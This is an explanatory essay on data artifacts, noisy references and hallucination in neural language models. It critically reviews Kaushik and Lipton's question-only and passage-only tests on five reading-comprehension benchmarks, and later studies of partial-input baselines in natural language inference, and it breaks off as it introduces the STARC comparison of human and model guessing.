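# Data artifacts and the sensitivity of neural models to spurious patterns in training data

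## Datasets, artifacts and noise: the basic concepts

A neural network that classifies, answers questions or writes text learns its behaviour from examples. Its builders collect a dataset of inputs paired with the desired outputs, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters until it predicts those outputs well. Builders may create a dataset by paying people to write sentences or running a script over Wikipedia, and such methods leave unintended patterns in the data, which networks also learn. As a result, some models get high test scores without doing the task, and others write fluent sentences containing facts missing from their input.

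In *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020), a paper on generating text from tables, Filippova writes that deep networks, though powerful, are sensitive to data artifacts and pick up the noise in their training data. An artifact is a regularity in a dataset that predicts the target but that a model was not meant to learn. It comes from how people collected the data. A network is sensitive to artifacts if its predictions come to depend on them. Noise, in her usage, means phrases in a target text that nothing in the input explains, and a network that picks up noise learns to produce such phrases itself.

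For the artifacts, she cites *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018), which found that question-answering models could often do well without the question or without the passage. "Artifact" is her word for this finding; Kaushik and Lipton write of benchmarks whose difficulty is "poorly characterized". She gives no citation for the noise. Their paper supports her on artifacts, but the models they tested picked answers from a list or marked a span in a passage, and none wrote free text. Getting from artifacts to noise therefore takes a further argument, based on the objective that engineers use to train both kinds of model.

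### Pairs, the intended mapping and log loss

In supervised learning, a dataset consists of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the target. In natural language inference, a task common in this literature, x is two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and y is one of three labels: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In text generation, x may be a table of facts about a person and y a human-written sentence about that person. The input is called the source, and the human-written sentence is called the reference.

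The intended mapping is the relation between x and y that the dataset's builders have in mind. For inference, it is the logical relation between the two sentences. For tables, it is roughly "describe the table's contents in good English". Nobody can write either mapping down as a formula, which is why people use machine learning, with examples in place of the formula.

A model assigns a probability q(y|x) to each possible target y for an input x. The log loss on an example, also called cross-entropy loss, is −log q(y|x), where y is the target in the dataset. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset.

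It helps to see which model would get the lowest possible average. Let p(y|x) be the frequency with which each target goes with each input in the distribution that the dataset samples. Then

average log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the targets are given the inputs, and it does not depend on the model. KL(p‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data, and it reaches zero only when the two agree. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, start from the fact that expected log loss is the sum of these two terms, and argue that minimizing it forces a model to reproduce every variation in the data, including invalid references. The ideal model under log loss reproduces the data as collected, and the builders' intentions affect training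 only through the pairs they chose to include.

Suppose the three inference labels are equally common overall, but hypotheses containing a negation word are labeled "contradiction" 80 percent of the time and each of the other two labels 10 percent of the time. A model that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of one third and has a cross-entropy loss of 1.10 per example. A model that only checks for a negation word can lower its average loss on those hypotheses to 0.64 without looking at the premise. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, whether the reduction comes from detecting negation words or from comparing the two sentences.

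A model that really compared the sentences could get close to zero, and training sometimes does produce this intended mapping. But the negation word stays useful wherever the comparison leaves the model unsure, and in some datasets an unintended rule fits the targets perfectly. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy dataset with this property and trained a small network on it to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules separate the two classes: the shape of the object, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and the location.

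The network learned the location rule. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the experimenters broke the link between location and object. All three rules can bring the loss equally low on the training pictures, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that no network could have inferred from those pictures which rule its makers intended. Something else, such as the architecture, has to determine which rule a network learns. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have learned this shortcut.

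An ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem either. Researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test parts, so any artifact in one is also in the other.

### Generating text one token at a time

For a label, q(y|x) is a list of three or perhaps a hundred probabilities. There are far too many possible sentences to list, so a text generator works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and factors the probability of a whole sentence into a product:

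q(y|x) = q(y₁|x) · q(y₂|x, y₁) · q(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the source and all the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log loss of a reference is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

To produce a text, the generator computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that, after "So long and thanks for", assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most likely token, here "all". Under sampling, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "the" about one time in three. During training, the model receives the correct preceding words from the reference at each position instead of its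 own earlier choices. This practice is known as teacher forcing.

The model can thus predict each token from the source and from the words so far. After "was born in", a place or a year is likely whatever the table contains. The model can use the birth year if the table gives one, but even without it, the model can guess from the phrase alone what kind of word comes next, and the sentence will read just as well.

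The sum also treats all the words of a reference alike, so a word that somebody added from outside knowledge enters the loss in the same way as a word that the source supports. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in their survey, *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, that maximising the likelihood of the reference word by word does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful to its source.

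### An artifact and a piece of noise

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a large inference dataset. For each premise, they had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. A worker contradicted it by writing that the woman is not taking money for any of her sticks, and the label is correct. But adding a negation is a quick way to write a contradiction, and workers did it so often that negation words predict the label across the dataset. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, stress that artifacts do not make any single example incorrect, and that the fault lies in the skewed distribution of the sample.

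Filippova illustrates noise with an example from biographies. The source table lists a person's name and profession, writer, but no nationality. The reference reads roughly "so-and-so is a french writer". This may be true, but nothing in the table determines the word "french", so a model that has only the table can only guess it.

A careful reader can find this second kind of defect in a single pair by checking the reference against the source phrase by phrase. Finding the negation artifact requires counts over many examples, or a model that does suspiciously well when given only part of the input.

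The term "noise" covers only the content of a reference, because a source never fixes the exact wording and nobody wants it to. Kang and Hashimoto separate variation that a model should learn, such as paraphrase, from variation that it should not, such as invented facts. How much of the content counts as noise depends on how much background knowledge the reader is allowed to use. Filippova points out that a birthplace of Paris suggests that someone is French, though there are exceptions, and that a midfielder whose club is Juventus is surely a soccer player, even if no field in the table gives an occupation.

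Filippova also uses "noise" and "hallucination" interchangeably. It is clearer to call such content in a reference "unsupported" and keep "hallucination" for what a model generates. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. "French" would be extrinsic, the kind that Li and colleagues attribute mainly to mismatches between source and reference.

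### Why a model can learn noise

Unsupported content in text usually follows a pattern, unlike random noise, which averages out over enough data. Kang and Hashimoto show an example from Gigaword, a dataset of news articles and their headlines. The article text announces that Microsoft is finally unveiling a new system for personal computers, and the headline adds that the upgrade becomes available to businesses "Thursday". The text does not give the day, but a weekday is an ordinary way to end a headline.

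A model can reduce its loss on an unsupported word such as "Thursday" without learning which day is correct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it spreads its probability evenly over 20,000 words at the last position. Its loss on "Thursday" is then 9.9. If it has learned to put a quarter of its probability on the five working days, in equal parts, the loss is 3.0, which is more than two thirds lower. But the model can't determine from the article whether the headline will include a day, so it has to keep some probability on weekdays for other, similar articles too, and under sampling it will generate a weekday for a quarter of them. Kang and Hashimoto conclude from their example that a model that assigns high probability to the unsupported "Thursday" must frequently invent dates elsewhere.

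Regular noise of this kind fits the definition of an artifact because it comes from how the pairs were assembled, helps predict the target, and is not part of the intended mapping. The negation word is a cue in the input, whereas the weekday is predictable from the earlier words of the target and the habits of headline writers. I think Filippova's citation is reasonable as an analogy, since the same loss produces both effects. But establishing that noisy references make generators hallucinate requires experiments on generators, not on answer selection.

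Noise is not the only cause of hallucination. Filippova attributes unfaithful output primarily to imperfect training data, but Ji and colleagues point to work in which models still hallucinated when source and reference hardly diverged. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that even with training data free of false statements, a language model whose probabilities are calibrated to that data will make errors on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern links the person to the date. If 20 percent of the birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The result applies to base models, before later training teaches them to withhold answers; a system that answers "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list makes no such errors. Kalai and colleagues treat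 false statements in the training text as a separate, additional source of error, which they list under "garbage in, garbage out".

### Where the pairs come from

Which defect a dataset has depends a good deal on how its builders obtained the pairs.

People can write the examples, as they did for SNLI. Writers who have to produce thousands of sentences fall into habits, and these habits typically leave artifacts that reveal the label.

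Templates can generate question-answer pairs. bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks, was made this way and has a vocabulary of only about 150 words, compared with nearly 120,000 in a dataset made from CNN news stories. Even if every pair is correct, the examples vary so little that a model may find the answer from a fragment of the input.

Researchers can also use rules to mine pairs from existing text. This method, called heuristic collection, is the usual way to get enough data for a generator. WikiBio, the dataset in Filippova's experiments, takes the fact box of a Wikipedia article as the source and the article's first sentence as the reference. The person who wrote that sentence didn't have to stick to the facts in the box, so the typical defect is reference content that the source doesn't support. Kaushik and Lipton warn that when a program builds a dataset of fill-in-the-blank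 questions, the dataset can be published and used in many later studies without anyone spending much time reading it.

Each of these defects can also occur with other methods. Journalists who write summaries of their own articles add facts that the article lacks, and mined questions can be as guessable as templated ones. Examples written by language models contain artifacts too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis do well on inference data from language models, as they do on data from crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, which may mean that the models' writing shares patterns that crowd workers' writing lacks.

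## Kaushik and Lipton's tests with the question or the passage removed

A reading-comprehension example consists of a passage, a question about it and the correct answer. By 2018, researchers had published hundreds of papers on this task, many of which credited their gains to better ways of matching questions with passages. Kaushik and Lipton, both at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that for many of the datasets nobody had reported how well a model could do with only the question or only the passage. A model that does well without the question can't be relying on such matching. They removed the question or the passage from every example in five popular benchmarks and trained existing models on what was left.

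### The five benchmarks

The stories in bAbI come from a simulation that works like an old text adventure game, in which characters walk between places and pick up or drop objects. The program prints each action as a short sentence and generates questions whose answers it can look up in the simulated world. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) designed each of the 20 tasks to test one skill, such as counting or combining two facts. In one story, John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the question is where the football is. A task typically has four characters, six places and three objects. Weston and colleagues meant the tasks as a minimum, because a system that fails one of them will probably fail on real text that needs the same kind of reasoning.

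Three of the other benchmarks use fill-in-the-blank (cloze) questions. In *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) built the Children's Book Test (CBT) by taking 21 consecutive sentences from a children's book and deleting a word from the last one. The first 20 sentences are the passage, the sentence with the gap is the question, and the model chooses from ten candidate words. The missing word is a name, a common noun, a verb or a preposition, and the wrong candidates are normally other words of the same type from the same excerpt.

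CNN's website summarises each news article in a few bullet points. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, turned these into about 380,000 training questions by deleting one entity, such as a person or a place, from a bullet point and using the article as the passage. They also replaced every entity in the article and the question with an arbitrary marker, so Jeremy Clarkson might become "ent212".

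Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) built the Who-did-What dataset from pairs of independent news articles about the same events. Each question is the first sentence of one article with a person's name deleted, and the passage is the other article. The model chooses from two to five people, whose real names stay in the text. At first, always choosing the first person in the passage gave the right answer 60 percent of the time, and always choosing the most frequent person did so 61 percent of the time. Onishi and colleagues therefore discarded about half of the questions, selected so that these two rules and two simple language models scored no better than random guessing, which gets 32 percent. A second, "relaxed" training set has milder filtering and more questions, but the same test set is used for both.

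SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is the only one of the five whose questions people wrote. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers read a paragraph from Wikipedia, write up to five questions about it and highlight the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. The researchers asked the workers to use their own words and disabled copying from the paragraph. The dataset has 107,785 questions on 23,215 paragraphs. A model gets no list of candidate answers and has to mark where the answer starts and ends in the paragraph.

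### The models and the damaged data

Kaushik and Lipton used three models, one of which was a key-value memory network that they ran on bAbI and CBT. This network stores a passage as a list of entries, each with a key for finding it and a value to read out. It compares the question with every key, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds the weighted values to its representation of the question. In these tests, it repeats this process three times before it answers.

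A gated attention reader also goes over the passage several times, refining its representation of each word. It then distributes its attention over the words of the passage and adds up the attention each candidate receives. A candidate with many mentions can accumulate a high total, and Onishi and colleagues note that readers of this design directly use how often an answer occurs. Kaushik and Lipton ran the gated attention reader on CNN, Who-did-What and the name and common-noun portions of CBT. For SQuAD they used QANet, which encodes the passage and the question separately, relates them to each other and predicts an answer span. An ensemble of QANets led the SQuAD leaderboard at the time.

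To build the passage-only data, Kaushik and Lipton kept each passage with its correct answer and assigned it a random question. The model still receives a question, so its architecture can stay the same, but the question has no connection with the answer. bAbI has about four characters to ask about, so the random question will sometimes be the original one. If the draw is independent, these matches don't help the model, because it can't distinguish them from the other draws and using the question doesn't improve its predictions in training.

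For the question-only data, Kaushik and Lipton randomised the passage. For models that must select their answer from the passage, they made passages of random gibberish with the candidate answers scattered throughout. This choice affects some of the scores, most of all those for SQuAD.

### The scores

The key-value memory network had these accuracies on bAbI, in percent:

| Task | Answer | Full | Question only | Passage only |
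|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One supporting fact | place | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| 2. Two supporting facts | place | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| 3. Three supporting facts | place | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| 4. Two-argument relations | place | 100 | 22 | 59 |
| 5. Three-argument relations | person or object | 99 | 34 | 31 |
| 6. Yes/no questions | yes/no | 100 | 50 | 48 |
| 7. Counting | number | 94 | 48 | 85 |
| 8. Lists | objects | 97 | 34 | 79 |
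| 9. Negation | yes/no | 99 | 64 | 63 |
| 10. Indefinite knowledge | yes/no/maybe | 98 | 44 | 47 |
| 11. Basic coreference | place | 94 | 17 | 71 |
| 12. Conjunction | place | 100 | 15 | 74 |
| 13. Compound coreference | place | 94 | 18 | 94 |
| 14. Time | place | 96 | 18 | 50 |
| 15. Deduction | animal | 100 | 34 | 64 |
| 16. Induction | colour | 48 | 26 | 47 |
| 17. Position | yes/no | 57 | 48 | 48 |
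| 18. Size | yes/no | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| 19. Path finding | directions | 30 | 10 | 21 |
| 20. Motives | place or motive | 100 | 70 | 100 |

Kaushik and Lipton obtained the following percentages on the other four benchmarks. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Benchmark | Model | Full | Question only | Passage only | Random guess |
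|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, names | memory network | 35.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 | 10 |
| CBT, common nouns | memory network | 37.6 | 32.4 | 24.4 | 10 |
| CBT, verbs | memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 | 10 |
| CBT, prepositions | memory network | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 | 10 |
| CBT, names | gated attention | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 | 10 |
| CBT, common nouns | gated attention | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 10 |
| CNN | gated attention | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 | about 4 |
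| Who-did-What | gated attention | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 | 32 |
| Who-did-What, relaxed | gated attention | 69.1 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 32 |
| SQuAD, exact match | QANet | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 | – |
| SQuAD, F1 | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 | – |

Kaushik and Lipton don't list the random-guess rates, which follow from the number of candidates. They list the gap between each full model and the better of its two partial versions, but three of these gaps don't match the scores they report. For the gated attention reader on names in CBT, for example, they print a gap of 17.5 points, but the scores give 24.3. They report one score for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so a difference of a point or two means little.

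### bAbI and the 50 percent line

Kaushik and Lipton write in their abstract that passage-only models score more than 50 percent on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks. Their table shows only 13 tasks above 50 percent, with task 14 at exactly 50. Either the unrounded score for task 14 was slightly higher, or the abstract should say "at least 50 percent".

The choice of 50 percent as the threshold matters more than the miscount. Four of the tasks (6, 9, 17 and 18) have yes/no questions, which random guessing answers correctly half the time. The passage-only score of 53 percent on task 18 is therefore barely better than chance. On task 9, the two partial models score 63 and 64 percent, while the two simplest baselines of Weston and colleagues, which saw both story and question, scored 62 and 64. One would expect such similar scores if nearly two thirds of the answers were the same word. Excluding tasks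 9 and 18 leaves 11 tasks above the threshold.

When the answer is one of six places, a blind guess is right only about 17 percent of the time, so 50 percent is a high score. The question-only model scores roughly 17 percent on most of these tasks, but the passage-only model gets 86 percent on task 2 and 94 percent on task 13. It doesn't have to choose among all six places, since a short story may mention only two or three, but that is itself a result of how the program writes the stories.

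Task 18 has the opposite pattern, with 91 percent accuracy for the question alone and 93 for the full model. Its questions ask, for example, whether a box will fit in a suitcase. If the simulation gives objects similar sizes from one story to the next, a model can learn which objects are big and ignore the story. Kaushik and Lipton offer no explanation, but guessing common answers can't account for the score, because a recurrent network that Weston and colleagues trained on the complete task got only 52 percent. That network evidently failed to learn a cue that was enough to reach 91 percent, so how much a partial input predicts depends on the model as well as the data.

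Kaushik and Lipton also list tasks 3, 13, 16 and 20 as cases where the passage-only model matches the full one. On tasks 13 and 20 both models score 94 percent or higher, so the full model's score is no evidence that it used the question. The results on tasks 3 and 16 don't show that those tasks are easy, because the full model did not learn them. On task 3 the passage-only model gets 60 percent and the full model 39, although the full model has all the same information and could have ignored the question. Its training must have gone badly. On task 16 the scores are 47 and 48 percent, but an extended memory network of Weston and colleagues had solved that task completely, with the help of labels marking the relevant sentences.

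Kaushik and Lipton write that the memory network represents bAbI passages as bags of words, which discard word order. Weston and colleagues designed task 4 so that a bag of words would fail on it, because questions such as "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" contain the same words but have different answers. The network still scored 100 percent on this task, so the implementation presumably kept some information about word order, contrary to the description.

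### How much of a children's story a model needs

In CBT the question is an ordinary sentence with a gap, and the words around the gap often determine what fits. Given only that sentence and the candidates, the gated attention reader finds the missing name 50.6 percent of the time. People whom Hill and colleagues had tested in the same way scored 52.0 percent. Kaushik and Lipton observe that their question-only result beats 16 of the 19 results on names in Hill and colleagues' paper. Two of the other three are human scores, so only one model had done better, and it was given the passage as well.

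But the passage clearly helps with names. It raises the gated attention reader's accuracy from 50.6 to 74.9 percent, and people's from 52.0 to 81.6. A researcher who sees only the 74.9 could easily credit all of it to understanding the story, though the model can reach about two thirds of that score without the story.

On verbs and prepositions, the memory network does better without the passage, scoring 55.7 percent against 52.5 with it on verbs, and 56.9 against 55.2 on prepositions. As in bAbI task 3, this partly reflects the weakness of the full model. Hill and colleagues had published much higher scores three years earlier. Their recurrent language model got 81.3 percent on verbs from the sentence alone and 81.8 with the passage. One of their simpler models also did better without the passage, by a wider margin, with 61.4 percent on verbs from the sentence alone and 42.1 with the passage.

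Hill and colleagues built CBT to compare types of word, and they had already reported that people rely on the wider context for names and nouns but not for verbs and prepositions. Some later users of CBT left out the verbs and prepositions. *Dependent Gated Reading for Cloze-Style Question Answering* (2018) did so because simple language models had already reached human level on them. The reversal is therefore a reason not to average all four types into one reading-comprehension score, but it reveals little about CBT that Hill and colleagues had not reported.

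Kaushik and Lipton also cut the 20-sentence passage to its last sentence, just before the question, and tested a version of the memory network that stores whole sentences. With only that sentence, accuracy barely changed on names, from 22.6 to 22.8 percent, and rose on prepositions from 34.1 to 37.9 percent. It fell from 48.8 to 45.0 percent on verbs and from 31.6 to 24.8 percent on common nouns.

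In the preprint's abstract, Kaushik and Lipton wrote that only the last sentence is needed for "comparably accurate prediction". They dropped the word "comparably" in the conference proceedings, but the stronger claim does not hold. The model finds fewer than a quarter of the names on a test where the gated attention reader finds three quarters, so it isn't accurate with any number of sentences. Hill and colleagues had already found that storing whole sentences works badly on this benchmark. The experiment shows that this network made little use of the other 19 sentences, and Kaushik and Lipton limit the claim to "some models" in their discussion section.

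### Names and markers

Who-did-What and CNN both consist of news articles with entities to fill in, and Kaushik and Lipton tested the same model on both. The passage-only version scores 14.8 points below the full model on Who-did-What and 39.5 points below it on CNN. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that names explain the difference. Unlike CNN, Who-did-What keeps them, so a model can memorise facts about particular people during training and use them on the test.

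In one question from the dataset, for example, the manager of the football club Tottenham has hinted that he will let an unnamed player leave "if the Bulgaria striker makes it clear he is unhappy". The choices for the missing name are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov, so anyone who knows that Berbatov is Bulgarian could answer without the article. A passage-only model doesn't see the word "Bulgaria", but it could still learn that some people are the missing name more often than others.

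Hermann and colleagues anonymised the CNN data to stop models from answering without using the article. They give the example of a headline about a bra that helps women beat breast "X", where a language model would fill in "cancer" whatever the article said. Their program finds the expressions in an article that refer to the same entity, replaces them with one marker, and shuffles the markers every time it loads the example, so "ent212" may stand for Clarkson one time and a bank the next. A model can't apply what it learns about a marker to another example, so it has to use the article to determine who did what.

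Anonymisation leaves clues in the article, such as how often a marker occurs. Always choosing the most frequent entity gets 33.2 percent on the CNN test set, five points less than the passage-only model's 38.3. For names in CBT, Hill and colleagues report 33.5 percent for the same rule, and the passage-only model gets 40.8. Much of what the model learned in both datasets could be counting, which suits its design. Counting no longer works in Who-did-What, because Onishi and colleagues filtered the questions until the most frequent person was right only 33 percent of the time. The passage-only model still reached 52.2 percent, using something other than the shortcuts that the builders had thought of and filtered out.

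Part of this may come from the list of choices. Onishi and colleagues listed the people in the passage but left out those mentioned in the question, so a person who appears in the passage but not in the list probably appears in the question. If Kaushik and Lipton replaced the question and kept the list, their passage-only model still had this information about the original question.

The raw gaps also exaggerate the contrast between the two datasets. A random guess is right 32 percent of the time on Who-did-What and about 4 percent of the time on CNN, where an article has about 25 entities. The passage-only model achieves 58 percent of the full model's improvement over random guessing on Who-did-What and 46 percent on CNN. By this measure, CNN is still harder to answer from the passage alone, but by a smaller margin.

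Its question-only score is also odd. With the names gone, a question should give very little information about which marker is correct, yet the model gets 25.6 percent, six times the rate of random guessing. Kaushik and Lipton don't say how often each candidate occurs in the gibberish passages. If candidates kept their original number of mentions, the model could count them, and the score would partly reflect information from the passage they meant to remove.

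Kaushik and Lipton conclude that CNN seems the most carefully designed of the cloze datasets they tested, despite problems that others had found. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, had given a simple classifier eight types of clue about each entity, such as its frequency and whether the words next to it in the article also appear next to the blank. The classifier got 67.9 percent, more than any of the neural networks of Hermann and colleagues. The most useful clue was matching neighbouring words. This requires both the article and the question, so tests that remove one of them can't detect it, and a benchmark that passes may still require very little reading.

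Anonymisation also damaged some of the questions. In one article, the program gave Kate Middleton and the Duchess of Cambridge separate markers, so a model that chose the wrong marker was marked wrong. Chen and colleagues thought that models could not answer most of the remaining 20 percent or so of the CNN questions because of such data preparation errors.

### Marking a span in SQuAD

SQuAD seems hard to answer without both the question and the passage. QANet's F1 score falls from 79.1 to 14.8 without the question and to 4.0 without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton call the benchmark "unusually carefully-designed" and attribute the question-only result to its format, since a model that must mark a span has to consider the passage. When there are only ten candidate answers, a model can rule out those that don't fit the sentence. A SQuAD paragraph contains hundreds of possible spans, and a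 model can't tell from the question alone where in the paragraph the answer is.

The question-only score is nevertheless a poor measure of how well the answers can be predicted from the questions alone. Kaushik and Lipton built the substitute passages by placing the answers to all relevant questions in random order and filling the gaps with random words. SQuAD has on average 4.6 questions per paragraph. If "relevant" means the questions on the same paragraph, a model that could identify where each answer began and ended would be right about one time in five by choosing at random. It should do better on a question that begins with "when" if only one of the answers is a date. QANet's exact match was 0.6 percent, so it mostly failed to pick out the answers from the random words. Its score would almost certainly have been higher if Kaushik and Lipton had given it the same answers as a list.

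The passage-only score also has a maximum. Without the question, a model gives the same answer to every question on a paragraph, so if the answers all differ, it can get at most one right per paragraph. That is 23,215 of 107,785 questions, or about 22 percent. QANet's exact match of 10.9 percent is about half of this maximum, so the paragraph alone gives some information about which phrases people ask about, probably because some phrases, such as dates and names, make natural answers. Passage-only models score low on SQuAD partly because each paragraph has several questions, and a single guess can't answer them all.

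### Recommendations and incentives

Kaushik and Lipton say they don't want to blame the builders of these datasets, and most of their advice concerns reporting. They recommend that papers introducing a dataset include question-only and passage-only scores from strong models, and that papers proposing a new model report these scores next to the full score. Suppose a new way of matching questions with passages raises accuracy by three points. If the passage-only version of the model also gains three points, the model has become better at classifying passages, not at matching them with questions.

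Kaushik and Lipton also ask researchers to test how much of the passage a model requires, for instance by shortening it as they did with CBT. Without such a check, nobody knows whether a 20-sentence passage tests the reading of all 20 sentences. Their own experiment is also a reason to run the check with a good model, since a poor one may fail to use most of the text because of its own limitations.

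Kaushik and Lipton warn that a program can produce cloze data without anyone reading much of it. They conjecture that the builders of such datasets think less about what answering the questions involves, and so overlook more weaknesses. The results on the five benchmarks only partly support this. SQuAD, whose questions were written by people, did best, and bAbI, which was generated by a program, has the most tasks that a model can solve from part of the input. But bAbI isn't a cloze dataset. CNN is one, and it held up well because Hermann and colleagues had anticipated shortcuts and built a defence against them. SQuAD also has a different answer format from the others, so its result can't be attributed to human authorship alone.

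Finally, Kaushik and Lipton worry that careful testing may hurt a researcher's chances of publication. They speculate that conferences are more likely to accept a dataset paper if it omits unfavourable results, and that reviewers who want new architectures favour authors who give an unsupported explanation of why a model works over those who remove its unnecessary parts. They present no evidence for this. In the papers that introduced two of the benchmarks they tested, Hill and colleagues had published question-only scores for people and for several models, though not for their best one, and Onishi and colleagues had disclosed that a one-line rule solved 61 percent of their questions before filtering. But neither paper reported training the strongest available model on only half of each input, which Kaushik and Lipton considered the decisive test.

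## What a partial-input score proves, and the results on later benchmarks

A partial-input baseline is a model trained and tested on only part of each input. If it does well on new examples, that part predicts many of the answers, so a model can solve some of the dataset without the rest. But the baseline is a separate model, so its success doesn't show that a model trained on whole inputs ignores the missing part. Its failure doesn't show that the dataset is free of artifacts either, because the baseline may have missed a pattern in the part it received, or a pattern may involve both parts together.

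### Patterns that need both parts

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built altered versions of SNLI to show how partial-input models can miss patterns that span the premise and hypothesis. For one version, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A model given only the hypothesis can't beat chance, because each hypothesis appears once with every label. A model given the full input can read the label directly from the premise.

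A premise-only baseline would expose this trick, so Feng and colleagues designed a second version with six code words. They added one to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the combination gives the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
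| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so the two code words together determine the label, but either one alone leaves all three labels equally likely. If the dataset contained only these nine combinations, with no sentences to understand, a full-input model could still reach 100 percent accuracy, while premise-only and hypothesis-only models would stay at one third.

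They also looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. A classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 70.1 percent from the hypothesis alone, 74.6 percent from the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, and 88.3 percent from the full input. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera", the model correctly chose contradiction, apparently because children near a camera in the training data are usually smiling. It can't have compared the two sentences, because it had only one word of the premise, though that word is arguably weak but real evidence about the boy's mood.

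Real benchmarks, including CNN with its clue from neighbouring words, have had the same weakness. SWAG is a dataset of multiple-choice sentence completions whose wrong answers were selected to fool a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers, yet BERT easily solved it with the full input. Feng and colleagues warn that this kind of selection may produce data just hard enough to defeat the chosen baselines.

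### Whether full-input models use the missing part

One way to test whether a model uses the premise is to change the premise and see if the answer changes. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting classifier had answered correctly, and rewrote 300 premises by hand so that a different label became correct. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. This is false under the original premise, where she is walking the ox in a green field. In the new premise, she is sitting on it in the Sahara.

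On the rewritten examples, a model that used only the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa, which was given the full input, was right on about 73 percent of them, so it clearly used the premises. Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70 percent, but in their own results it was only 42 percent when the label changed from neutral to entailment. RoBERTa scored 91 percent on the ordinary test set, and the difference may reflect some reliance on the hypothesis or harder examples. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", since a high score shows that a model could be ignoring the context but not that it is.

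Rewriting by hand limits the size of such a test. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) instead replaced each premise with one from a random example in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the correct label becomes neutral. A model that had answered entailment or contradiction should therefore change its answer. On MNLI, a dataset like SNLI with more varied sources, twelve models did so only 47 to 82 percent of the time. On RTE, a smaller inference dataset, the models that had learned the task did so at least 97 percent of the time.

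The best hypothesis-only model beat always choosing the most common label by 26 points on MNLI and by about 10 on RTE, so for inference the partial-input score was a correct warning. It was misleading in reading comprehension, where the partial-input baselines beat the most common label by 32 to 71 points, but the full-input models changed their answers over 95 percent of the time when given the wrong passage. One of these baseline scores, 98.5 percent on SQuAD 2.0 from the question alone, is hard to reconcile with QANet's near-zero result on the original SQuAD, so the inference results are firmer evidence.

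A model that only checks whether the two sentences share words can pass this swap test, because a random premise will usually change its answer. But swapping the premise has an advantage over deleting it. A model trained on full inputs has never seen an example without a premise, so deleting the premise may change its answer just because the input is unfamiliar.

### Guessing by people and by models

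In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) compared a model's guesses with people's on two multiple-choice datasets. RACE contains school exam questions. Berzak and colleagues built the other dataset, OneStopQA, from *Guardian* articles and gave every question three kinds of wrong answer. One reflects a misreading of the relevant sentences, one draws on a different part of the passage, and one sounds plausible but has no support in the text.

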